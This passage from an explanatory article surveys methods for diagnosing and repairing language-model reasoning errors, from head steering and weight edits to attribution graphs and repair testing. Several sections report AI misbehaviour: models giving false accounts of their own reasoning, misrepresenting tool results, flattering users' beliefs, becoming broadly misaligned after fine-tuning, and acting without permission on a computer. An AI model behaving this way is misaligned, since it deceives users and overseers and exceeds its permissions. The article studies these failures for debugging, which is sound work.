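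Most heads were also unselective. Rai and colleagues conclude that these models fail because many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones. Their repair, RASteer, works like this:

1. Sort the components by how many bracket counts they are accurate for.
2. Break ties with an F1 score. This combines recall (how often the component promotes the right token when the prompt calls for it) with precision (how often a token it promotes is the right one). A component promotes a token if it gives it at least half of its highest logit.
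3. Multiply the outputs of the top-ranked components by a constant between 1.1 and 2.0 at every position. The team chose the constant on a separate set of examples.

In a made-up example, the reliable heads raise the logit of "))))" relative to ")))" by 2, and the rest of the model lowers it by 3. The total is −1, so the model writes three parentheses. Multiplying the reliable heads' outputs by 1.6 changes the total to 3.2 − 3 = 0.2, so the model writes four.

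When Rai and colleagues strengthened GPT-2 XL's top ten heads, its accuracy rose from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on all four parenthesis counts, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. They looked for the reason for this exception but didn't find it. Strengthening neurons had little effect.

The jump from 0% to 100% is less dramatic than it looks, because prompts with the same bracket count differ only in a number from 100 to 999 that is irrelevant to the answer. A small shift in the logits can therefore flip all 150 test cases at once. The team acknowledges that synthetic data may have exaggerated the effect.

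They also checked for damage on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. With 20 strengthened heads, CodeLlama solved one fewer problem, Pythia one more and Llama2 nine more. With up to 60 heads, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

For arithmetic, the team strengthened the top 30 heads on problems with two numbers:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
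|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.5% → 17.5% | 19.7% → 23.7% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 25.4% → 31.7% | 0% → 2.5% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.3% → 84.3% | 87.9% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

The largest gain, 20 points, came from a model that was weak at multiplication. Llama 3 8B, which was already fairly good, gained between 0.1 and 6 points. GPT-2 XL still couldn't add, perhaps because it had no reliable addition heads to strengthen.

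Using activation patching to rank heads and choose which to strengthen worked only in the models with over a billion parameters. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening RASteer's top ten heads gave an accuracy of about 100%, but adding five heads that patching had identified at earlier positions reduced it to 4%. Those five heads matter for the task, but they affect the answer only through later components, and strengthening them seems to disrupt the computation.

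In Pythia-6.9b, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised accuracy to about 100%. If the team had tested only one set, that set might have looked like the only place to repair the model.

### Repairs that change the weights

A developer can make RASteer permanent by multiplying each chosen head's output matrix by the same constant. Most weight edits are more selective. A common kind adds a rank-one matrix to a weight matrix $W$:

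$$(W + \mathbf{b}\mathbf{a}^{\top})\,\mathbf{o} = W\mathbf{o} + (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{o})\,\mathbf{b}$$

The edit adds a steering vector $\mathbf{b}$ with a strength that depends on how well each input $\mathbf{o}$ matches $\mathbf{a}$. This suits correcting a wrong fact, because $\mathbf{a}$ can match the subject (such as "Space Needle") and $\mathbf{b}$ can promote the new answer. It is much less clear what $\mathbf{a}$ should match to correct an early "Multiply".

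Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, cite evidence that repeated editing can also undo earlier edits, weaken safety-relevant behaviour or make the whole model collapse. A specialised editing method may not be necessary. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of well-chosen weights beat the leading editing methods and scaled to 100,000 edits and to models with up to 72 billion parameters.

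Wang and colleagues used selective fine-tuning for the commonsense errors described above. They trained only the 32 heads they had linked to recalling facts and the one MLP layer they had linked to ranking them, about 0.3 billion of Gemma2-9B's parameters in total. They trained on StrategyQA and also tested the model on three other commonsense benchmarks.

| Model | Training | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA | WinoGrande |
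|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | None | 70.7 | 75.7 | 73.0 | 61.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | All weights | 79.0 | 74.3 | 70.9 | 60.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | Selected weights | 80.3 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama2-7B | None | 62.5 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
| Llama2-7B | All weights | 77.3 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 52.7 |
| Llama2-7B | Selected weights | 78.5 | 64.1 | 63.2 | 61.1 |

For Gemma2-9B, selective training did slightly better than full training on StrategyQA. It also raised the other three scores by an average of 1.8 points, while full training lowered them by 1.5. (The paper's text gives a gain of 2.6, which doesn't match its table.) The team describes a similar trend in Llama2-7B, but selective training still lowered that model's scores by more than four points on two benchmarks. Full training was much worse, lowering its CommonsenseQA score by 13.5 points.

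The comparison with full fine-tuning doesn't show whether the diagnosis helped, because training any 3% of the weights might preserve other skills. Testing this would require a control that trains an equal number of randomly chosen heads, which the comparison doesn't include.

### Does finding the cause show where to repair it?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) raised this doubt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using causal tracing, a form of activation patching, on GPT-J-6B. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 92% as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. The researchers then restored the original MLP outputs a few layers at a time to see which layers raised the probability of "Seattle" again. Those layers seemed to store the fact, which made them the obvious ones to edit.

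One study compared the tracing result at each layer with the success of an edit there for 652 facts, using the rank-one editing method ROME. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where developers normally apply ROME to GPT-J, edits tended to be slightly less successful for facts with a stronger trace (a correlation of −0.13).

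ROME left little variation for the trace to explain, since its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it, and the trace still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes. Tracing would then show where the model carries a fact, but not necessarily where to change it.

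One reply is that the tracing found the wrong mechanism. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that output-based methods tend to pick the components that extract a fact for the answer instead of those that look it up earlier, and that edits to the extraction components are less robust. On this view, localisation can still guide a repair if it identifies the lookup components.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested Alpaca-7B on questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They used probes to find the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads most closely linked to truthfulness. Simple steering worked much better at these heads than at 16 random ones, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was localized there.

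They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, and the located heads lost their advantage. Edits at random heads often worked just as well, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five of the edits matched full fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had scored well with the probes.

A fixed change, such as scaling a head or setting it to zero, can only use what the head already does, so the choice of head matters. Training, by contrast, can produce the desired answer from many places in the model, so a successful trained edit is very weak evidence that the developer found the cause.

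In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the control missing from the study by Wang and colleagues. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on general science questions. Training only the 800 weight matrices in the arithmetic circuit worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random matrices. None of the three raised arithmetic accuracy above its starting level.

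They attribute this to the circuit moving during training. They tracked it throughout fine-tuning and found that attention components changed roles a lot, while MLP components were more stable. The developer may therefore freeze matrices that the model would have come to rely on. When the team used a larger circuit, localisation did beat random selection. Locating the circuit in a fully fine-tuned copy, then training only those matrices in the original model, also helped. This takes two rounds of training, but a developer could do it in practice.

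Chen and colleagues think localisation looks better in studies of factual knowledge because MLP layers store much of that knowledge. Even for factual knowledge, the advantage in their own test was small. When they trained Mistral-7B to forget hazardous biology, the model got 73.6% of the questions wrong with located components and 71.6% with random ones.

Broader regions seem to matter more consistently. Ramnauth and Scassellati taught Llama 3.1 8B five kinds of invented material by training small added matrices in either a quarter of its layers or all of them. With matrices only in the early layers, the model learned new word meanings almost as well as with matrices in every layer (97.2% against 99.7%). It was also better at not applying a new meaning where it didn't belong (68.0% against 39.7%), but 44 points worse at using it in new contexts.

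For multi-step procedures, which are closest to reasoning, the middle layers transferred best of the three regions. Most of the predicted differences also appeared in four other model families. These experiments involved teaching new material instead of correcting errors, so they are only a rough guide to where a repair should go.

I would therefore use the diagnosis to choose the kind of repair and where to try it first, then test whether that location is a good one. If applying the repair to the same number of randomly chosen heads works just as well, the location doesn't matter for this repair, regardless of what the trace showed.

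### New training data, and tracing a failure to the old data

If the model lacks the skill altogether, it needs more training. To fix the early "Multiply", the developer could generate thousands of nested-bracket expressions with correct solutions. The set should include expressions like (7\*14)+7, where multiplying first is right. Otherwise the model might learn to always add first.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require written solutions, but the model has to succeed sometimes. If it solves a problem 30% of the time, 94% of batches of eight attempts will contain at least one success to reward. At a 1% success rate, only 8% will. Worked examples are a better starting point for problems that the model almost never solves.

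The developer might also want to know which existing examples taught the mistake. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer this, but nobody could afford it. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

$$I(z, q) = \nabla_{\theta} \log p(q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta} \log p(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $q$ is the output to explain and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The left-hand gradient is the direction that makes $q$ more likely, and the right-hand one is the direction in which $z$ pushes the weights. If they align, counting $z$ more heavily in training would make $q$ more likely. The matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the final weights, which affects how far the weights would move. For "Multiply", $\log p(\text{Multiply}) - \log p(\text{Add})$ is a better choice than $\log p(q)$, because otherwise the top results may be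 texts that make both words more likely.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, $H$ has about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The method also requires the training data, so a developer who downloaded Llama can examine only the examples from their own fine-tuning.

The main result for reasoning comes from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), which ranked documents containing 2.5 billion tokens of training text by their influence on two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but usually not to simple mathematical problems. The same documents tended to influence the models' answers to many mathematical problems of the same type, often by demonstrating a method in formulas or code.

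A reasoning error may come from thousands of texts that each contribute a little, or from a lack of examples with nested brackets, so the developer is unlikely to fix it by deleting one bad document. Influence scores can only rank documents that exist, so they can't reveal a missing one. But the developer can use them to guess which kinds of text to add or remove, then test the guess with a small fine-tuning run.

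### Checking the repair

The developer should choose the test cases before trying any repair, because it is easy to keep adjusting a multiplier until the results on one particular set look good.

| Test | What it checks | In the arithmetic example |
|---|---|---|
| The original failures | Whether the repair works at all | The expressions that led to the diagnosis |
| Unseen cases of the same failure | Whether it generalises | New digits in a\*((b+c)+d), and the same problem in words |
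| Similar problems the model already solved | Whether it overcorrects | (7\*14)+7, where multiplying first is right |
| General benchmarks | Whether it damages other skills | Word problems, code, general knowledge, refusals |
| The same edit on random components | Whether the location matters | Equally many random heads with the same multiplier |

Ramnauth and Scassellati's test set is a good template for the second and third rows. For each lesson, it has 5 questions of the familiar kind, 5 paraphrases, 6 questions that require the model to generalise, and 6 that look similar but to which the lesson doesn't apply.

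For the last row, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses a "ratio over random", which is the share of an edit's effect that falls on the intended features, divided by the same share for random components. A ratio of 1 means that the choice of components made no difference. One can make the same comparison by counting repaired failures. If editing the chosen heads fixes 40 cases and editing random heads fixes 35, most of the gain does not depend on the diagnosis.

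If the software samples the model's tokens, the developer should also rerun the unchanged model. When failures were collected after a single wrong answer, some of them will have been bad luck. If the unchanged model solves them 30% of the time on a second try, about 15 out of 50 will look fixed without any repair. The model will also get some problems wrong that it solved the first time.

Suppose the repair fixes 40 of 50 failures but breaks 2% of 5,000 sound answers. It repairs 80% of the failures but creates 100 new ones, so accuracy on the 5,050 problems falls from 99.0% to 97.8%.

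Whether the repair is worth using depends on how common the failure is in practice. If a share $f$ of the problems currently fail, the repair helps when

$$0.8f > 0.02\,(1 - f)$$

which means that $f$ has to be above about 2.4%. On ten-operator expressions, where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fails 47.2% of the time, the same repair would raise accuracy from 52.8% to 89.5%. On a task that the model already gets 99% right, it would do harm.

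The threshold is uncertain. With only 50 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the repair rate is 67% to 89%. The interval for the breakage rate is 1.6% to 2.4%. The best ends of both intervals give a threshold of about 1.8%, and the worst ends give about 3.5%. Testing more failing cases would narrow this range faster than testing more sound ones.

Applying the repair only under certain conditions can greatly change the result. If a trigger switches it on in 90% of the failing cases and only 5% of the sound ones, the repair would fix 36 failures and break about 5 sound answers. This assumes that the sound answers that set off the trigger are no easier to break than the rest, which may be optimistic because they probably resemble the failures. Reading the 100 broken answers can help decide whether to give up on the repair. If most are expressions like (7\*14)+7, the repair overcorrects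 and a better trigger might prevent this. If they have nothing in common, the edit is probably disrupting the model in general.

### What certification would take

A repair that passes all these tests can still fail on an input that nobody tried. Only a proof, or certification, would rule that out. Advocates of certification want to prove specific properties of a model, not that it will never make a mistake. They compare this to ordinary software, where one can prove that a particular routine uses memory safely even though one can't prove that a browser will never crash.

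Running every bracketed expression with three operators would take about 7.5 hours at 100 tokens per trace and 5,000 tokens a second. The results would cover all of those expressions, but only with the same prompt, including the instruction before the expression, at temperature zero and on the same software and hardware. Rounding differences between machines can change a token when two candidates are nearly tied.

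Larger domains need formal methods. Tools such as Reluplex and Marabou were built for networks that use ReLU, which either passes a number through or replaces it with zero. Fixing one of these two cases for every neuron makes the network a linear function, and the tool can then check whether any input in the domain breaks the rule. The number of combinations doubles with each neuron, though the tool can skip many of them. Reluplex's best-known test used aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each.

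Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has more than 450,000 MLP neurons, and they use a smooth function instead of ReLU. Attention is a bigger obstacle because it multiplies activations by one another and passes the results through a softmax. A tool can calculate upper and lower bounds on these values, but the bounds usually widen from layer to layer. They may end up too wide to show that "Add" always scores higher than "Multiply", even if it does.

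One can also extract the circuit responsible for a behaviour and prove that it matches a short program. Researchers can do this for some small circuits, but the proof covers only the circuit. In Pythia-6.9b, two separate sets of heads could each fix the bracket errors, so a proof about one set could hold while the other changes the answer. The proof would also have to bound what the rest of the network can contribute. Attention mechanisms that are easier to verify might help with future models, but they won't help someone repair an existing one.

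A more basic difficulty with word problems is that nobody has formally defined all the ways to ask one, or what makes a reasoning step in ordinary language correct. Without these definitions, a tool has no formal statement to prove.

Demanding certification for every repair would therefore rule out nearly all useful repairs to current language models. A statistical bound is often good enough. If a repaired model makes no mistakes on 5,000 randomly chosen problems, its error rate on that kind of problem is below about 0.06% with 95% confidence. This result is little evidence of how the model handles inputs chosen to make it fail. If the arithmetic has to be right every time, the sensible repair is to have the model pass the expression to a calculator, which is small enough to verify. The model could still copy the expression wrongly, but another program can check the copy when the original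 expression is available.

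## What debugging looks like in laboratories and research groups

A developer with one wrong trace and a limited budget should start with the checks that take minutes, and train new transcoders only if quicker methods haven't settled the question. The table lists the methods in that order for a model of about 8 billion parameters. The resource estimates are rough guesses and assume the developer already has working code.

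| Step | Rough cost | Stop if | Go on if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the exact tokens in a reference implementation | Minutes | The error disappears, which points to the serving software or to sampling | The weights still favour the wrong token |
| Sample the problem and its variants | An hour | The failure is too rare to matter, or a new prompt or a calculator fixes it | It recurs on new variants and the simple fix isn't acceptable |
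| Resample from each step | Hours | The model never solves the problem, so it probably needs training | The chance of success drops at a particular step |
| Ask for the needed fact separately, then use a lens or probe | Hours | The model lacks the fact | The model has the fact but writes something else |
| Patch and knock out components | A day | A few heads correct unseen failures and random heads don't | The effects are spread out, or the repair breaks other answers |
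| Draw attribution graphs with existing transcoders | Days | Changing one early feature corrects most failures, or ten graphs in a row explain nothing | No transcoders exist for this model and the failure is costly |
| Train new transcoders | Perhaps a week on dozens of GPUs | The first graphs are still unreadable | Nothing dearer is left, so retrain the model on examples |

A further step is worth taking only if its result could change the repair. If $p$ is the chance that it will, $v$ is what the better repair would save and $c$ is the cost of the step, the developer should go on when

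$$p\,v > c$$

Tracing a failure with attribution graphs is worth up to two days if it has a one-in-five chance of leading to a narrow repair that would save ten days of retraining and testing. If the team is going to retrain the model on nested brackets anyway, the chance of saving that time is close to zero.

Setting the limit before starting helps, because after a week of reading graphs almost any feature begins to look meaningful. The order can also change, since a group that already has transcoders for its model may find it quicker to draw one graph than to patch 1,024 heads at every position.

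### Transluce and the neurons behind 9.11

In 2024, language models often answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Steinhardt's NeurIPS talk that year, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, describes how his research organisation, Transluce, investigated this error with an interface called Monitor. Monitor shows which groups of neurons were active when the model produced an answer, and lets the user suppress a group to see whether the answer changes. When Transluce suppressed the groups it suspected, the model compared the numbers correctly.

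Monitor depends on a readable description of each neuron. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They kept the cost low by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model to write them. They report that the descriptions match a human expert's on automated measures.

In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a reader describes asking Llama how many Rs are in "berry". Llama answered zero. Transluce's Monitor tool showed clusters of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is also an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

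One person found this satisfying explanation in very little time, but it rests on one prompt, and "two" is a likely guess for the number of Rs in a short word. A better test would ask about many other words, some with one R and some with none, and compare the result with that of suppressing equally active neurons from unrelated clusters. If the rupee explanation is right, writing "the letter r" instead of "rs" should also fix the answer, without access to the neurons.

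Neither case changed the released model. The suppression works only while the interface applies it, and the weights belong to Meta.

### Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was selling at the time. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features.

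For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a two-step path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the two-step path, the team inhibited the Texas features in the real model and activated California features recorded from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

For 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths. One estimated the sum as near 92, the other computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the team asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1. A developer who believed this explanation would look for a carrying mechanism that doesn't seem to exist.

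The example closest to the early "Multiply" is `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, which Claude correctly completed with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards writing 9, but they also fed later features that used 9 as an intermediate value. Features for the type of expression favoured this second route. The model therefore needs some signal that the calculation isn't finished. In Llama's error on `7*((5+9)+7)`, the equivalent signal would indicate that an addition remains inside the brackets, so it would be sensible to look at features for the type of expression.

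Most of these were correct answers, but the team also examined some failures. In one, Claude made up a paper for a real author, and the team found some evidence that features for a familiar name had switched off its default tendency to decline. The model recognised the author but answered as though it also had information about the author's work. In another, someone suggested an answer to a maths problem, and the model worked backwards from it to invent an intermediate value that would fit.

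The team reports getting satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When a graph was readable, an experienced person could spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting the time spent on experiments to confirm it.

At that rate, a developer would have to trace about four wrong steps to understand one, which is a full day's work if each takes two hours. Ten unreadable graphs in a row would happen only 6% of the time ($0.75^{10}$), which is why the table sets the limit at ten. This calculation treats the prompts as independent, though. Errors of the same kind are probably readable or unreadable together, so a developer who is tracing only one kind could reasonably stop sooner.

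Lindsey and colleagues aimed to study the model, not repair it, and their changes to its features lasted only for the experiments. By February 2026, Anthropic was using these methods to assess a model's behaviour before launch. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes attribution graphs and sparse-autoencoder features as practical tools for this work. The assessment found more misaligned behaviour in some areas, such as acting without permission when using a computer, but Anthropic judged that none of it affected the decision to release the model.

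### OpenAI's comparison of good and bad completions

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the features behind unwanted answers rather than wrong calculations. Their method would also suit reasoning errors, because it needs only one model and a prompt that the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes doesn't.

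They sampled pairs of completions from the same prompt, one bad and one good. For each completion, they estimated how much every feature in a middle layer had contributed to it:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t - \bar{\mathbf{a}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

$\mathbf{a}_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The gradient $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the rate at which the completion's loss rises as the activation changes, and a lower loss means a more probable completion. The score is high if a feature is unusually active and makes the completion more likely. They averaged the score over the prompt and subtracted the good completion's score from the bad one's.

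Unlike patching, this method works with two samples from the same prompt, because the gradients differ even when the activations don't. In the arithmetic example, suppose a feature's activation is 4 above average, and its gradient is −0.3 for the loss on "Multiply" and 0.1 for the loss on "Add". Its scores are 1.2 and −0.4, a difference of 1.6, so the feature is a candidate cause of the failure.

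The paper distinguishes this from ranking features by gradient alone, which finds features that could produce a completion, whether or not they were active. The difference matters for debugging because a last-layer "multiplication" feature could make Llama write "Multiply" almost anywhere, but it can explain only the cases in which it was active.

The sparse autoencoder has about 2 million features, far too many to test one at a time. Estimating their effects is much quicker but has the same weakness as attribution patching.

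In one experiment, researchers collected 35 pairs of completions from a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. In another, they collected 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both experiments, they took the 100 features with the largest difference between the paired completions, strengthened or suppressed them one at a time, and had GPT-5 grade the new completions.

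Many of the features changed the behaviour more than random ones did. They also did better than the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one. The authors don't find this surprising, since only the first set was chosen for its estimated effect on the output. But the result is useful because a developer can get the better list without a well-behaved version of the model for comparison.

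The same feature, called "provocative" in the paper, ranked first in both experiments. It was most active in heated political writing, and strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted validation by 40%.

Suppressing the feature permanently would be risky, because the model presumably needs it to discuss politics or write an angry character. It is also unclear why one feature would cause two such different faults. The feature may be a shared cause of both, or it may push the model so far from its normal style that several kinds of bad answer become more likely. The post reports no change to a released model.

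### Tools and compute

Public tools now cover most of the steps in the table for a few small models. The *circuit-tracer* library draws attribution graphs. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform, lets people browse features, steer models and trace graphs in a web browser. It also offers the Jacobian lens, and in August 2026 it introduced interp-engine, a library for running interpretability experiments.

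Someone debugging Llama can start with existing features. Zhao and colleagues released their transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, together with the labelled reasoning steps. Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope* page has sparse autoencoders that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained for the base version of that model. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, comes with sparse autoencoders for two instruction-tuned models, a Llama and a Qwen.

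It is worth saving copies of anything a diagnosis depends on. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* introduced an online interface to the features of Llama 3 8B, but the company had deprecated the interface by February 2026.

Training new transcoders takes much more compute than using existing ones. Each of the 32 that Zhao and colleagues trained converts 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features and back, which takes about 1.07 billion weights. Together, the 32 have about 34 billion weights, more than four times as many as the model they are used to explain, and fill about 69 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

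The team trained them for four epochs on 10 billion tokens with 32 H200 GPUs. At the usual six operations per weight per token, that is about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or roughly a week if the GPUs run at 40% of peak speed. This is probably an overestimate. Only 128 features are active at a time, so an efficient program can skip part of the work, and the loss had generally levelled off after about 4,000 steps.

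A team may not need to train new transcoders or sparse autoencoders for every version of its model. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders further on a million chat conversations because they were studying a chat model, but this made little difference to error detection. The AUROC rose by 0.2 points on Boolean logic and 1.8 on GSM8K, and fell by 1.1 on arithmetic. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o and used it to study fine-tuned versions.

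A developer who has fine-tuned a model can first try the base model's transcoders on it. If their outputs match the fine-tuned model's MLP outputs much less closely than they match the base model's, their features probably miss whatever the fine-tuning added, which may well be the source of a new error.

### Long traces

Zhao and colleagues left out reasoning models that search and backtrack, because a convoluted trace can obscure the computation behind a single step. Their choice makes sense for research, but developers in 2026 mostly need to debug such models.

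One difficulty is the number of active features. A trace as long as the average one in *Thought Anchors* would have about 17 million of them in Llama's transcoders. Zhao and colleagues limited each graph to 4,096 features, which would allow about one per token for a trace of that length.

A more basic difficulty is that an attribution graph explains one token, given all the text before it. Suppose a model writes a wrong number at token 1,000 and uses it at token 4,000. A graph for the later token can lead back to the number in the text, but no further. To find out why the model wrote the number, the developer has to draw another graph at token 1,000, which may lead to an even earlier sentence.

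Following every such link would take far too long. It is better to resample from each step until the deciding sentence is clear, and then draw graphs to explain a few tokens in that sentence. On puzzles with known rules, a developer could narrow the search with two methods from 2026, using Li, Wang and colleagues' tree of deductions to choose the step and Shen and colleagues' criteria to choose the tokens within it.

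Backtracking also lets the developer choose between repairing an error and repairing the model's failure to catch it. If a model makes a sign error and usually catches it two sentences later, the failure to catch it may be the better target, since a working check would also catch other mistakes. The developer would then compare matched traces that contain the same error, some where the model goes back and some where it doesn't.

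All of this relies on traces that people can read. In its research on emergent misalignment, OpenAI found it useful to inspect the chains of thought of current reasoning models but warned that this may not remain true. If traces become less informative, the low-effort steps near the top of the table will narrow the search less, and developers will have to rely more on activations.

### Agents that call tools

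When an agent uses tools, part of the text comes from outside the model. Suppose an agent has to evaluate 7\*((5+9)+7) with a calculator and reports 105. It may have sent the calculator 7\*(5+9)+7, which does equal 105. Or the calculator may have returned 147 and the agent misreported it. A researcher can tell which happened in seconds by reading the tool log, before examining any activations.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a case study on the model misrepresenting what its tools had returned. To investigate such a case, the developer can keep the trace up to the tool's output, change the number the tool returned, and rerun the model from there to see whether its report changes too. If the report stays the same, the model is probably using an answer from elsewhere, such as its own calculation. The developer can then test which attention heads attend to the tool's output.

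Rerunning an agent that uses tools is harder than rerunning a model that only produces text, because a search engine may return different pages tomorrow. The developer therefore has to save every tool output along with the tokens. Saved outputs are enough for reading activations, but if a patch leads the agent to send a different query, the tool has to run again from the same state to produce a result. The developer needs an isolated copy of the environment for this, especially if the agent can send emails or delete files.

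*When Failures Propagate*, the 2026 study of document-searching agents, examines agent behaviour, specifically how a fault spreads from one round to the next. To find the model component that caused the first fault, a researcher would run the same tests as for any other wrong token, at the position where the agent wrote the bad query.

### How much of the work a model can do

Labelling features by hand is slow, so several groups have used language models to do it. Steinhardt reports that 8-billion-parameter models described neurons as well as humans did, or slightly better.

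*ADAG* (2026) automates the reading of a whole attribution graph. It groups the graph's nodes into 64 clusters by which inputs affect them and which outputs they promote, and a language model then describes each cluster. The test case was again the question of what the capital of the state containing Dallas is, this time mostly because people had already worked out by hand how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers it. One of the clusters got the label "Dallas Texas".

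*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) studies Gemma-2-2B using about 2.5 million public features. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts with the same structure but different content. The features' responses to these prompts help to show what each feature represents. For the early "Multiply", the new prompts could keep the brackets and change the operators.

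Both demonstrations used short factual questions whose mechanism people already understood. When a developer is debugging a wrong reasoning step, nobody has a correct grouping to compare with, and a fluent description of the wrong cluster would look just as convincing as a description of the right one. Even with a good label, the developer has to change the feature and see whether the error goes away.

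An agent could probably run the early steps of the table already, because most of their stopping rules are numerical and a program can check them. But it will try far more hypotheses than a person would, and by chance some wrong ones will seem to work. The developer should therefore keep a set of failures that the agent never sees, and test on it only once, at the end.

### How much understanding a repair needs

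Interpretability researchers disagree about how fully they need to understand a model's mechanisms. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the original transcoder paper and of *Thought Anchors*, argues for pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers work on real models and judge their progress by measurable results, even if they only partly understand the mechanism. Leo Gao, whose sparse autoencoder training methods Zhao and colleagues followed, defends ambitious interpretability, a long-term effort to find circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He expects deeper understanding to carry over better when the model changes.

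A pragmatic developer investigating the early "Multiply" might stop after finding two attention heads whose removal corrects 80% of unseen failures and breaks almost nothing. An ambitious developer would also want to know how the model detects an open bracket, how that information reaches the verb, and why other signals sometimes outweigh it. The circuit responsible would be necessary if the behaviour disappeared without it, and sufficient if it produced the behaviour with the rest of the network switched off or held at average values.

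The published repairs so far support the pragmatic side. Rai and colleagues corrected bracket errors without explaining the whole circuit. In Pythia-6.9b, either of two separate sets of attention heads was enough to correct the errors, so neither was necessary, and accepting only a necessary set would have ruled out two good repairs.

Gao's argument is stronger for models that keep changing. Chen and colleagues found that attention components in Mistral-7B changed roles during fine-tuning, so a repair tied to particular heads may stop working after the next round of training. A researcher who knew only the numbers of two heads would then have to start again, but one who understood how the model handles brackets could look for the same mechanism in its new location.

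But starting again may take little work. If finding the two heads takes a day and the team releases a new version every three months, repeating the search takes four days a year, much less than explaining the full circuit. The full explanation is worth the work when it covers many failures, or when the team can't risk discovering after a release that the repair no longer works. To help choose between the two approaches, a developer could keep the last two checkpoints of their own model, diagnose the failure in the older one and measure how much of the diagnosis still holds in the newer one.
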